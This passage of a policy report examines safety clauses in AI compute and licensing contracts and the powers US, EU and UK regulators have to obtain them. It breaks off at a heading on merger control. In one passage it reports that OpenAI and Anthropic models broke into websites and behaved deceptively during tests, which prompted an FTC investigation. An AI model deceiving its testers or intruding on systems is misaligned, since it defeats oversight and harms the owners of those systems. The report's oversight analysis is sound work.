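# Government review of AI licensing and compute-supply contracts for safety terms

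## What do AI licences and compute contracts say about safety?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on private contracts. They rent computing power from data-centre owners, who buy chips from a few manufacturers, and customers use the finished models under licences and terms of service. Some clauses in these contracts bear on public safety. For example, a clause may forbid a customer to use a model for weapons work, require a company to report a break-in within a set number of hours, or let a data-centre owner cut off a customer. The parties negotiate these clauses mostly in private and for their own commercial reasons. Whether a government can read the clauses, learn of them in advance or change them depends on laws written for other purposes, chiefly competition, investor protection, export control and public purchasing.

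As of late 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom appears to have a general scheme for officials to review AI contracts for safety. They have partial powers, and how much those powers could achieve depends on what the contracts contain. A few contracts can be read in full or in part.

### Who signs what

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train AI models. Few of them own all the machines they need, so they sign compute contracts for the chips, data-centre capacity or cloud service on which the models train and run. They usually sign with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. Anthropic, for example, has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business, for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. CoreWeave (2025), a cloud provider that specialises in AI, put its contracts with OpenAI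 at about $22.4 billion after three rounds of signing between March and September 2025.

Chip sellers are in principle one step further removed, but in practice the roles overlap. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, owns shares in CoreWeave and must buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Amazon designs AI chips and rents them out itself. SpaceX trains its own model, Grok, and has rented capacity at the same sites to Anthropic since May 2026, according to a passage from its share prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026). SpaceX's arrangement matters for safety terms because a competitor with the right to cut off service has different incentives from a neutral provider.

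Business customers use AI models under either a model licence or model access. A model licence lets another party use, host, modify or resell the model, and few companies hold one on the scale of Microsoft's licence from OpenAI. Far more customers have model access, which is permission to use a model, usually over the internet, without receiving a copy. Customers seldom negotiate the terms of access. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, a school enters the agreement when it first uses the service or accepts the terms electronically, whichever is earlier. Customers often get access through a third company. More than 100,000 customers run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service, so Amazon's terms with those customers also matter.

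The last party is the outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a model for dangerous abilities or inspects a developer's safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator also needs a contract, which has to settle what the evaluator may see and publish. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is its general contract for firms that supply it with services, with a separate statement of work for each job, but an evaluator might well want something more specific.

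### Safety terms, and four things a government can do with them

A safety term is a contract clause that affects the risk of serious harm. The most familiar kind is a use restriction, which limits what a customer may do with a model or with rented machines. Cloud providers tend to put use restrictions in an "acceptable use policy", a separate document that the main contract incorporates. Customer checks come earlier in the relationship, when a seller finds out who the buyer is and whether the buyer appears on a sanctions list. How well these checks work can depend on the sales channel. Anthropic warned investors that its customer verification varies with how customers reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

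Testing clauses require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before release, or give a licensee or evaluator the time and access to do so. Security clauses protect, among other things, the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and which a thief would need to run a copy. Incident-notice clauses require one party to tell the other, or an authority, when something has gone wrong. Audit rights let one party check the other's conduct for itself. Suspension and termination clauses set out who can stop the service, on what grounds and how fast.

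It is hard to say exactly which clauses count as safety terms, because a clause about money can affect risk as much as one about testing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that about 80 per cent of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Lawyers would not classify such payment clauses as safety terms, but a developer bound by them would have to keep paying for idle machines if it halted training for safety reasons.

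Governments can issue a compulsory demand, a legally binding order to hand over documents or answer questions, as the US Federal Trade Commission did for its study of AI partnerships. Officials then learn what the parties agreed, typically after the parties have begun to carry it out. Governments can also require prior notification, which means the parties must tell an authority about a deal before it takes effect, and often then observe a waiting period. This gives officials time to review the deal, although the notice may describe the contract without reproducing its text.

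A content review goes further, because the authority examines the terms themselves and can approve, refuse or change them. A government can also prescribe a clause, either by passing a law that requires it in every contract of a certain type or by insisting on it in its own purchases. Officials can prescribe a clause without reading any individual contract in advance, but they will not know whether the parties included it unless someone checks later. An authority may have some of these powers without the others. For example, it may be able to obtain a copy of a contract but have no power to change its terms.

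### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

The best-known model licence in the industry, between Microsoft and OpenAI, is public only through the parties' own descriptions. Under an amendment announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve all its products to customers on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to.

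For years the agreement also contained a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until it reached AGI, which gave it a financial reason to announce that it had. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such announcement. Their joint statement of 27 February 2026 (reprinted in Willison 2026) left the definition of AGI and the procedure for determining it unchanged. Two months later the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

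Willison tentatively took those words to mean that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported without qualification that it was gone. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, stays closer to the announcement and concludes only that the payments no longer depend on AGI. It is hard to judge from a summary whether the definition and the panel still serve another purpose in the contract.

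The panel is a rare case of two AI companies agreeing by contract to let outsiders rule on what a model can do. Its role, however, was to check a commercial trigger. A finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have changed what the companies owed each other, but nothing in their account of the panel suggests that it could have asked for more testing or delayed a release. The April terms deal with exclusivity, payment and duration, so they affect safety only indirectly. Because OpenAI is free to run its products on any cloud, more providers will host them, each under its own contract, and an authority that wants to know who can suspend the service would have more contracts to read.

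### What securities law brings into the open

Most of what outsiders know about compute contracts comes from disclosure rules meant to protect investors. Under Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rulebook on company disclosure, a company that offers securities to the public must file as exhibits any material contracts made outside the ordinary course of its business. It generally does not have to file ordinary-course contracts, but it must file any on which its business substantially depends.

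The test is applied to the company that files, so the same contract can be a compulsory exhibit for one party and exempt for the other. A specialist such as CoreWeave depends heavily on a customer like OpenAI, whereas Amazon or Microsoft could sign a contract of the same size and argue that the business would survive without it. OpenAI had filed for a listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its terms with CoreWeave became public through CoreWeave.

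Item 601(b)(10) also allows a company to redact parts of an exhibit without prior permission if the information is immaterial, meaning unimportant to an investor, and of a type the company treats as private or confidential. SEC staff may ask for an unredacted copy. A deadline for reporting a security breach could matter a great deal to the public but hardly affect the share price, and the rule gives the public no separate right to see it.

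SpaceX's listing shows how far the process can reach. SEC staff sent their first letter on 24 April 2026, seven weeks before SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to Deep Quarry, a newsletter that analysed the correspondence released by the SEC. In a letter of 29 May, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the staff noted that SpaceX had responded to an earlier comment by adding Anthropic's payment of $1.25 billion a month to its filing. They then asked what consideration SpaceX had given to filing the agreement itself, citing Item 601(b)(10). Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX depends on the contract, since it is worth about $15 billion a year to a company that took in $18.7 billion in 2025. SpaceX could answer that either side can leave the contract at short notice, which weakens the case that it depends on it. The staff only asked a question, and it concerned what investors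 should see.

The prospectus gives the deal's price, duration and termination terms. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), SpaceX at first disclosed that either party could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. An amended version, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, adds that this right begins only after the first three months. The added phrase doubles the minimum period for which Anthropic can count on the machines, from about three months to about six.

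SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that SpaceX could also reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This would appear to be the broadest safety term in any known compute contract, but Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the formal press release and could not establish whether the contract contains one. If it does, the clause's effect would depend heavily on who decides what counts as harm and whether SpaceX must first give notice. If it does not, SpaceX can still end the contract without giving a reason, but that is slower and need not have anything to do with safety. Musk has also said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became scarce.

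Anthropic filed its own registration statement on 26 October 2026. By then its arrangements with SpaceX's AI business had grown to as much as $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, and it had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic blacked out the total of its commitments, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a total of $900.9 billion, so a later version of the filing probably restored the number. The Mint article also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. These figures show the scale of the contracts and hint at how customers behave under them, but finding out which party may suspend the other requires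 the contract text.

### Two filed contracts

CoreWeave has filed the text of two large customer contracts. The *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI was signed on 7 and 8 May 2025 and covers "bare metal" service, in which CoreWeave supplies and maintains the machines and OpenAI runs its own software on them. The *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a broader range of cloud services. Both are framework contracts, with the quantities and most of the prices set in separate order forms. The table lists terms from the main text of both contracts. Attachments, such as the security standards, may contain others.

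| Safety term | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions | OpenAI must obey the law and CoreWeave's use policy; for a violation CoreWeave can claim indemnity only | Meta must obey the law and the use policy; any violation is a breach of contract |
| Customer checks | OpenAI vouches for its own identity and sanctions status | Meta vouches for the same |
| Testing before release | None | None |
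| Security of model weights | No specific clause; general duties to protect customer data | No specific clause; general duties to protect customer data |
| Incident notice | OpenAI has at most 72 hours; CoreWeave's deadline blacked out | Meta must act "promptly"; CoreWeave's deadline blacked out |
| Audit rights | OpenAI may probe CoreWeave's systems and ask about its security; no right in the other direction | Meta may ask about privacy and security practices; no right in the other direction |
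| Suspension | Closed list of grounds | At CoreWeave's discretion, on three broad grounds and for late payment |
| Termination | For uncured material breach or insolvency; cure period blacked out | For uncured material breach or insolvency; cure period blacked out |

The two contracts differ most over who can suspend service. Under section 2(d) of the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may suspend service only to comply with a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it, to comply with a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave, to carry out maintenance that both sides have agreed to, or because of events beyond its control. A separate clause covers unpaid bills. When it suspends service, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately, help OpenAI contest a court order if OpenAI wants to, and restore service as soon as it reasonably can.

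Nothing on the list clearly allows CoreWeave's engineers to shut down a model on their own judgment, even if they see good evidence that it is attacking computers elsewhere. Meta accepted much looser wording, under which CoreWeave may limit or suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" to protect the security or integrity of its own network or that of its suppliers. Even this wording protects the provider's systems and barely covers harm a model might do to outsiders.

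The exception for regulators is the part of section 2(d) most relevant to a government. The parties agreed that CoreWeave could obey an agency's order to shut down service. The exception does not cover informal requests or demands from an agency that has authority over OpenAI but not over CoreWeave. Such an agency would need a court order or something like it.

CoreWeave's remedies for misuse are just as narrow. OpenAI must follow the acceptable use policy, but section 3(a) leaves that policy out of its list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach. The omission was very likely deliberate, because section 9(c) makes indemnity CoreWeave's only remedy if OpenAI or its users employ the service unlawfully or against the policy. OpenAI must cover the cost of third-party claims, which the parties exempted from the contract's cap on damages, but CoreWeave may not terminate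 over the misuse. The use restriction therefore determines who pays for harm without giving CoreWeave any power to prevent it. OpenAI presumably wanted to ensure that no supplier could stop a training run over a disputed reading of a policy. Under the Meta contract, violating the policy is a breach, and CoreWeave could terminate if the breach were material and Meta failed to cure it.

If CoreWeave or OpenAI ends their contract, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service through a transition period, so termination would not stop the machines immediately either. The filed version of the contract does not show the minimum or maximum length of that period.

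CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI limits what it can learn about OpenAI's work, and therefore what it can act on. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or a binding official demand. It may collect statistics on matters such as uptime, error rates and use of capacity, provided that nobody could infer the data from them. The contract also gives CoreWeave no obligation "(or right)" to examine customer data for information that is subject to special legal requirements, whereas the Meta contract excludes only the obligation. Both contracts give way to legal duties, so a law that made cloud providers watch for dangerous uses could override these limits, but a voluntary code of conduct could not unless OpenAI agreed.

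The incident clauses cover lost or stolen information. Under the OpenAI contract, a "security incident" means that somebody has lost, disclosed or gained unauthorised access to confidential information, or has entered a subcontractor's facility that holds it. The theft of model weights from CoreWeave's servers would almost certainly qualify, although neither contract mentions weights by name. Dangerous behaviour by a model would not qualify if it exposed no confidential data. The clauses also don't require anyone to notify an authority. CoreWeave has promised Meta not to tell "relevant regulators" about an incident without Meta's written approval, unless data-protection rules require it. It must also give Meta a copy of anything it is legally obliged to report. Such promises are common in contracts about personal data, but when the customer is an AI developer, they would also prevent a worried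 supplier from voluntarily alerting a safety authority.

CoreWeave needs the customer's approval to use subcontractors for the core of OpenAI's service or for any part of Meta's. Subcontractors on Meta's service must also accept all the obligations that apply to CoreWeave. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause, and it extends duties in the customer's contract to companies that didn't sign it. The duties passed down here are mostly about data and confidentiality, but the same kind of clause could pass down a testing or incident-reporting duty if the customer's contract included one.

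The blacked-out passages that would matter to a safety reviewer include CoreWeave's deadlines for reporting incidents, the time a party has to cure a breach, the caps on liability and the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI has approved. CoreWeave also blacked out the list of claims for which OpenAI must indemnify it, but one of them, covering unlawful use and violations of the use policy, appears in the liability cap clause, which CoreWeave left legible. In several places, the words "this Agreement" are followed by a gap where one would expect the name of a companion document. A CoreWeave loan document, hosted by Boardroom Alpha, refers to an earlier master services agreement with OpenAI, dated 7 March 2025, and to an amendment whose date and counterparty CoreWeave has hidden.

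The missing attachments may be a bigger obstacle than the gaps. The OpenAI exhibit lists its annexes, including the acceptable use policy and the security standards, but does not reproduce them. Under the contract, the order form prevails over the annexes, and the annexes prevail over the body. The publicly filed text therefore ranks below documents that were not filed with it. An order form could, for instance, contain a testing duty or a wider right to suspend. Nothing indicates that one does, but a reader can conclude only that the body of the contract lacks such terms.

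Both contracts treat their own terms as confidential. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's written consent, which OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold, before it filed the agreement with the SEC. Each side may disclose the terms when a court or competent government body orders it to, or when the law otherwise requires it, but it must first try to warn the other side in time for that side to seek a protective order or contest the demand. CoreWeave therefore could not give an official the unredacted contract on request alone, and the official would have to cite a legal power to require it.

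## Can a regulator demand to see a contract?

Officials need a compulsory demand to see the pages missing from CoreWeave's filings, and several authorities can issue one. In the United States, these include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, and the Commerce Department, which has made demands under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry towards national defence. The European Commission can send binding requests to AI developers under the AI Act. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand documents from companies in most sectors.

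None of these authorities has a general right to inspect contracts. Each needs a purpose that its statute recognises. That purpose limits which contracts the authority can demand and tends to influence what officials look for in them.

| Power | Who can receive a demand | Purpose | How to object | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special report (section 6(b) of the FTC Act) | Most companies; banks and common carriers are exempt | Studying business practices, with or without a suspected violation | Ask the FTC to limit or withdraw the order | A few hundred dollars a day; a court can order compliance |
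| FTC civil investigative demand (section 20 of the same Act) | Anyone likely to hold relevant material | Investigating a possible violation | Ask the FTC to limit or withdraw the demand, then contest it in court | Nothing until a court orders compliance; then contempt of court |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Any person or company | Administering the Act, including studies of industry | Contest the demand in court | For wilful refusal, up to $10,000, a year in prison or both |
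| AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Checking compliance with the Act | Contest the request or the fine before the EU courts | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| CMA information notices | Companies and individuals with relevant information | Competition, merger, market and digital-market cases | Seek judicial review, or appeal against a penalty | Up to 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, and up to 5 per cent of daily turnover for each day of delay |

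### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

Section 6(b) is unusually broad because the FTC can use it without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. It can order a company to answer written questions about its business, practices, management and relations with other companies. The agency has used this authority for decades to study markets, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report and the fullest official account of AI contracts so far. Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish parts of what it learns when doing so serves the public interest, but the agency must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

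The study began in January 2024. News reports had described cloud companies investing billions of dollars in AI developers, which promised to spend billions on cloud services in return, but most of the terms remained private. The commissioners voted to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about three partnerships. They chose these three because press reports suggested they were the largest. By the time the staff report appeared, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion.

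The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each company 45 days to respond. The first item was "all agreements and related documents" for the partnership, including term sheets, schedules, attachments and side letters. The companies had to produce documents whole and unredacted unless a legal privilege applied, and to log each document they withheld in enough detail for staff to assess the privilege claim. An officer had to swear that the copies were complete. A similar order would supply the blacked-out passages and annexes missing from CoreWeave's public filings.

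The FTC demanded only agreements with the named partner. Anthropic had to hand over its agreements with Amazon and Google, but the order did not require it to include a contract with an outside evaluator. The companies also had to give the FTC anything they had submitted to other governments in related inquiries, such as those in London or Brussels.

The companies kept supplying information through September 2024, eight months after the vote, and the staff report followed in January 2025. A year is reasonable for a market study but far too slow for an official who needs to know whether a supplier can halt a training run already under way.

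### What the staff found

The cloud companies had some influence over the developers, but it varied a good deal. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and in at least one, the cloud company was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. FTC staff noted that the rights differed in how far they could affect a developer's daily work, and that the cloud companies had used them to different extents.

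Staff found that multiple partnerships had exclusivity terms that restricted the developer's ability to share benefits with rival clouds. One effectively required the developer to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own first. Staff were interested in how such terms might affect competition, but a parity clause could also hinder a cautious release. A developer that wanted to try a risky model on a few of its own customers would also have to offer it through the partner, unless the contract made an exception.

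The developers had also promised to spend heavily with their investors. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI committed to spending unspecified "billions" with Microsoft. Staff called this circular spending. One cloud company claimed publicly that separate teams had handled the investment and the cloud deal, but internal documents suggested that several respondents saw the two as linked.

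In another internal document, a cloud company considered what would happen if its partner ran out of money. The company concluded that it could resell the machines or use them itself, and would at least recover its costs. Newer compute contracts include non-cancellable commitments, but a supplier that can easily find another customer might agree to a clause releasing a developer that wants to pause training for safety reasons, because it would lose little by doing so.

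The findings on access to technology are the most relevant to safety. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, and in some cases the right to test or commercialise it. Staff counted models, training methods and source code as core technology. At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, and a respondent described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. At least one cloud company had the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Each additional company that holds a model, or knows how to build one, is another place from which it could leak. A safety reviewer would therefore want to know what security duties came with the access, but staff did not describe any.

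Readers of the public version cannot trace most of these terms to a particular contract. The FTC blacked out the details of revenue sharing, the matters on which one cloud company had a say, and many company names and quotations. The footnotes cite documents from respondents without identifying them. Many findings concern "at least one" partnership, so readers cannot tell whether the parity clause bound OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff also warned that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, and that their findings might not apply to other partnerships.

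None of the order's five specifications, which staff reprinted as Appendix A, mentions safety. The FTC did ask who influenced decisions to launch or discontinue products, and who could restrict access to them. A safety reviewer would ask both questions, but the FTC wanted evidence about competition. It did not ask about testing, incident notices, model-weight security or the right to suspend service. Since it demanded complete agreements, it would still have received any clauses on these subjects. One of the few mentions of safety in the report is a company spokesperson's remark to the press that regular meetings would ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". The FTC may well have had safety terms in its files since 2024 without anyone there having a reason to analyse them.

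The commissioners disagreed about what to look for next. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the detail on how the partnerships worked but dissented from the chapter on their possible effects, which covered access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching clouds and the flow of sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, joined her statement. She suggested that future work might examine whether the companies' contracts with each other include terms or design requirements meant to reshape consumer products "in ways that restrict free speech". One of her reasons was that some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI.

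Others might call some of the clauses Holyoak had in mind safety terms, for example a duty to filter a model's answers. The FTC would need the same power to obtain such a clause whether its leaders saw it as a safeguard or as censorship, so a right to read contracts does not by itself favour stricter safety terms.

### A later order that did ask about safety

Under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC used section 6(b) for a study that explicitly covered safety. On 10 September 2025, it sent orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The study was about AI companions and their possible effects on children and teenagers.

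The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required the companies to describe how they tested their products before release, what harms they looked for and which protective measures they considered. If they rejected a measure, they had to explain why. They also had to name any outside company that developed the underlying model or helped generate its answers, and to produce "the relevant licensing or other agreements" with it.

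The FTC has already demanded model licences as part of an inquiry into safety. That inquiry was about harm to individual users, some of them minors, and had little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. Section 6(b) probably allows a similar order about frontier models and the data centres they run on, but the commissioners would have to choose to issue one.

### Civil investigative demands and the 2026 investigation

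When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC could investigate an AI developer by sending a demand to the developer's cloud provider or evaluator, even if neither was a suspect, as long as the recipient was likely to hold relevant material. In November 2023 the FTC approved a ten-year resolution to speed up the use of these demands in investigations of AI products, although the commissioners kept control over when to issue them.

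A recipient normally has to discuss its objections with FTC staff before it can ask the commissioners to limit or withdraw the demand. If the commissioners reject the request and the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order. The company faces punishment only if it defies the court. Refusing can therefore gain a company time, but it usually leads to a public dispute with its regulator.

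The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, after incidents in which the companies' models broke into websites or behaved deceptively during tests. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to both companies, but the account of what the agency asked for comes from a single unnamed source.

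No report mentions compute contracts or model licences among the documents the FTC wants. A 50-page demand could easily include them, and even if it doesn't name them, some contracts might count as documents about incidents or safeguards. For example, if a model attacked another company from a rented data centre, investigators would want to know whether the data-centre owner had noticed and whether it had any duty to tell the developer.

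The investigation is about consumer protection, which limits how the FTC can use a contract it obtains. CoreWeave and OpenAI both know what they agreed to, so it would be hard to show that either had deceived the other. The contract would be more useful as evidence about promises to the public. If a developer promised customers that it would promptly report every breach, but its supplier had no duty to tell it about breaches, the FTC could argue that the promise was misleading.

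Regulators may also examine contracts with evaluators. The investigation covers METR, an independent research group that both developers used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Curi reported that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it has not named. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae and UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* both reported that the agency did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. In the share prospectus it filed the same day, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models'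 design. By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

Testimony could provide information that even an unredacted contract lacks. Investigators can ask an executive whether a supplier has ever suspended the company's service, who made the decision and how long it took.

### Demands in the name of national defence

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Presidents have delegated this authority to the Commerce Department. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, says that the department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter for defence. In 2022, it completed a survey of the supply chains for information and communications technology.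 Its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the power to a new use by ordering the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose AI models. The companies had to report how they trained the models and kept the training secure, who owned and possessed the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models misbehave. The department said it had begun requiring these reports by 29 January 2024.

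These reports covered several of the same subjects as safety terms, and the department did not have to read any contracts to get them. A developer had to disclose who held its weights even if no licence mentioned it. For some purposes this is better than content review, because officials learn what is happening rather than only what the parties promised. But the reports would not show whether a supplier could cut off a developer, or on what grounds.

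Critics of the order argued that the Act was meant to promote production and could not be used to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds both arguments legally dubious but concedes that the order was unusual. Earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order required developers to keep reporting indefinitely in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the ordinary surveys in 1992 because he thought they intruded on business owners in peacetime.

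President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but section 705 did not depend on it. A survey of compute contracts would be more traditional than Biden's reporting scheme. The Commerce Department could ask who rents how many chips from whom and which side can cancel, questions similar to those it has long asked about industrial supply chains. A bigger problem is that Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, and only until September 2025. The department could use section 705 in late 2026 only if Congress had extended the Act since.

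### The AI Act

The EU's power is the only one of the five that legislators wrote for AI. Under Article 91, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It can ask for the records that Articles 53 and 55 require providers to keep and any "additional information" it needs to assess compliance. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the power took effect for these providers on 2 August 2026. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

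Article 91 does not mention supply or licensing contracts. The European Commission would need to show that a contract would help it judge whether the provider was meeting its duties, and it could probably show this for some clauses but not others.

Model licences are the easier case because Article 53 requires the technical documentation to cover the model's licence and acceptable use policy. The AI Office can therefore ask about both without relying on the phrase "additional information". It is less clear whether the AI Office can ask for a licence negotiated privately with one large customer, though it could argue that it needs the actual terms to understand how the provider distributes the model and what customers may do with it.

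The argument for demanding compute contracts rests on Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its machines depends on the supplier for part of that security, so the security standards attached to its compute contract are relevant evidence. The supplier's deadline for reporting a breach is also relevant, because a developer cannot report a breach it does not know about. CoreWeave blacked out this deadline in both of its public contracts. The AI Office could also reasonably ask to see suspension clauses if a provider's safety plan relied on shutting a model down quickly, but it would find it much harder to justify asking for prices and discounts.

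This reading seems sound, but no court appears to have tested it. A provider could argue that the AI Office needs only a summary of the relevant clauses rather than the whole contract. The AI Office might accept a summary from a cooperative provider, but it would then have to trust the provider's choice of what to include.

Article 91 requests go to model providers, so the AI Office cannot use them to question a cloud company about its role as a supplier. But the model provider has its own copy of the contract, and a binding request would override most confidentiality clauses. The AI Office might also hear about a contract from a customer. Article 89(2) lets businesses that build a model into their own systems complain about its provider, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

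If the written answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to help. An evaluation is a better way to find out whether a model is dangerous than reading a licence that forbids dangerous uses, but it cannot establish who has the contractual right to switch the model off. In serious cases, the European Commission can then restrict the model's availability in the EU.

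Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, gives a false or incomplete answer, or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, while the FTC's daily penalty for a late special report would be negligible for a company that size. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

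The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety and security, including how providers protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The European Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The office required them to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

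Mondaq does not mention contracts in its description of either set of questions. A developer would still find it hard to answer the safety questions fully without describing some of its contracts. For example, it would have to say what access outside evaluators had in order to explain how it used them, and what the data-centre owner had agreed to do in order to explain its physical security. The AI Office does not appear to have announced any findings or fines from these requests.

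### The Competition and Markets Authority

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the CMA's powers come from several statutes. The Competition Act 1998 lets it demand any relevant document once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an anti-competitive agreement or an abuse of a dominant position. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it can demand information for merger cases and market studies without suspecting wrongdoing, but in a market study it must first publish a notice. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added a power to obtain information for overseeing the largest digital companies.

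Regulators can use any of these powers to obtain a complete contract, except for legally privileged material. The CMA can also send notices to suppliers, customers and competitors of the company it is examining, so it could obtain a compute contract from either party. The European Commission cannot send such notices to these other companies under Article 91.

The CMA has had reason to ask for the agreements behind several AI partnerships. According to the FTC staff report, the CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and in 2024 it opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection AI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It had closed all three inquiries by January 2025. Once a case is closed, the CMA would need another competition, consumer or digital-markets reason to demand the next version of the contract.

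Concern about dangerous models would not be enough on its own to justify demanding a contract. The British government's AI Security Institute has the relevant expertise, but it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no comparable power to demand documents. A developer could offer to show the institute its compute contract, but confidentiality terms like CoreWeave's would require it to get its supplier's consent first.

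## Must an AI deal be notified to an authority before it takes effect?

Merger control is the main law that lets officials see a private deal before it takes effect. It requires companies to notify a competition authority of large acquisitions and, in most places, to wait before completing them. Most AI contracts are not acquisitions, so a developer that rents data-centre capacity or licenses its model to several customers generally has no duty to notify one, however high the price.

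### How merger control works

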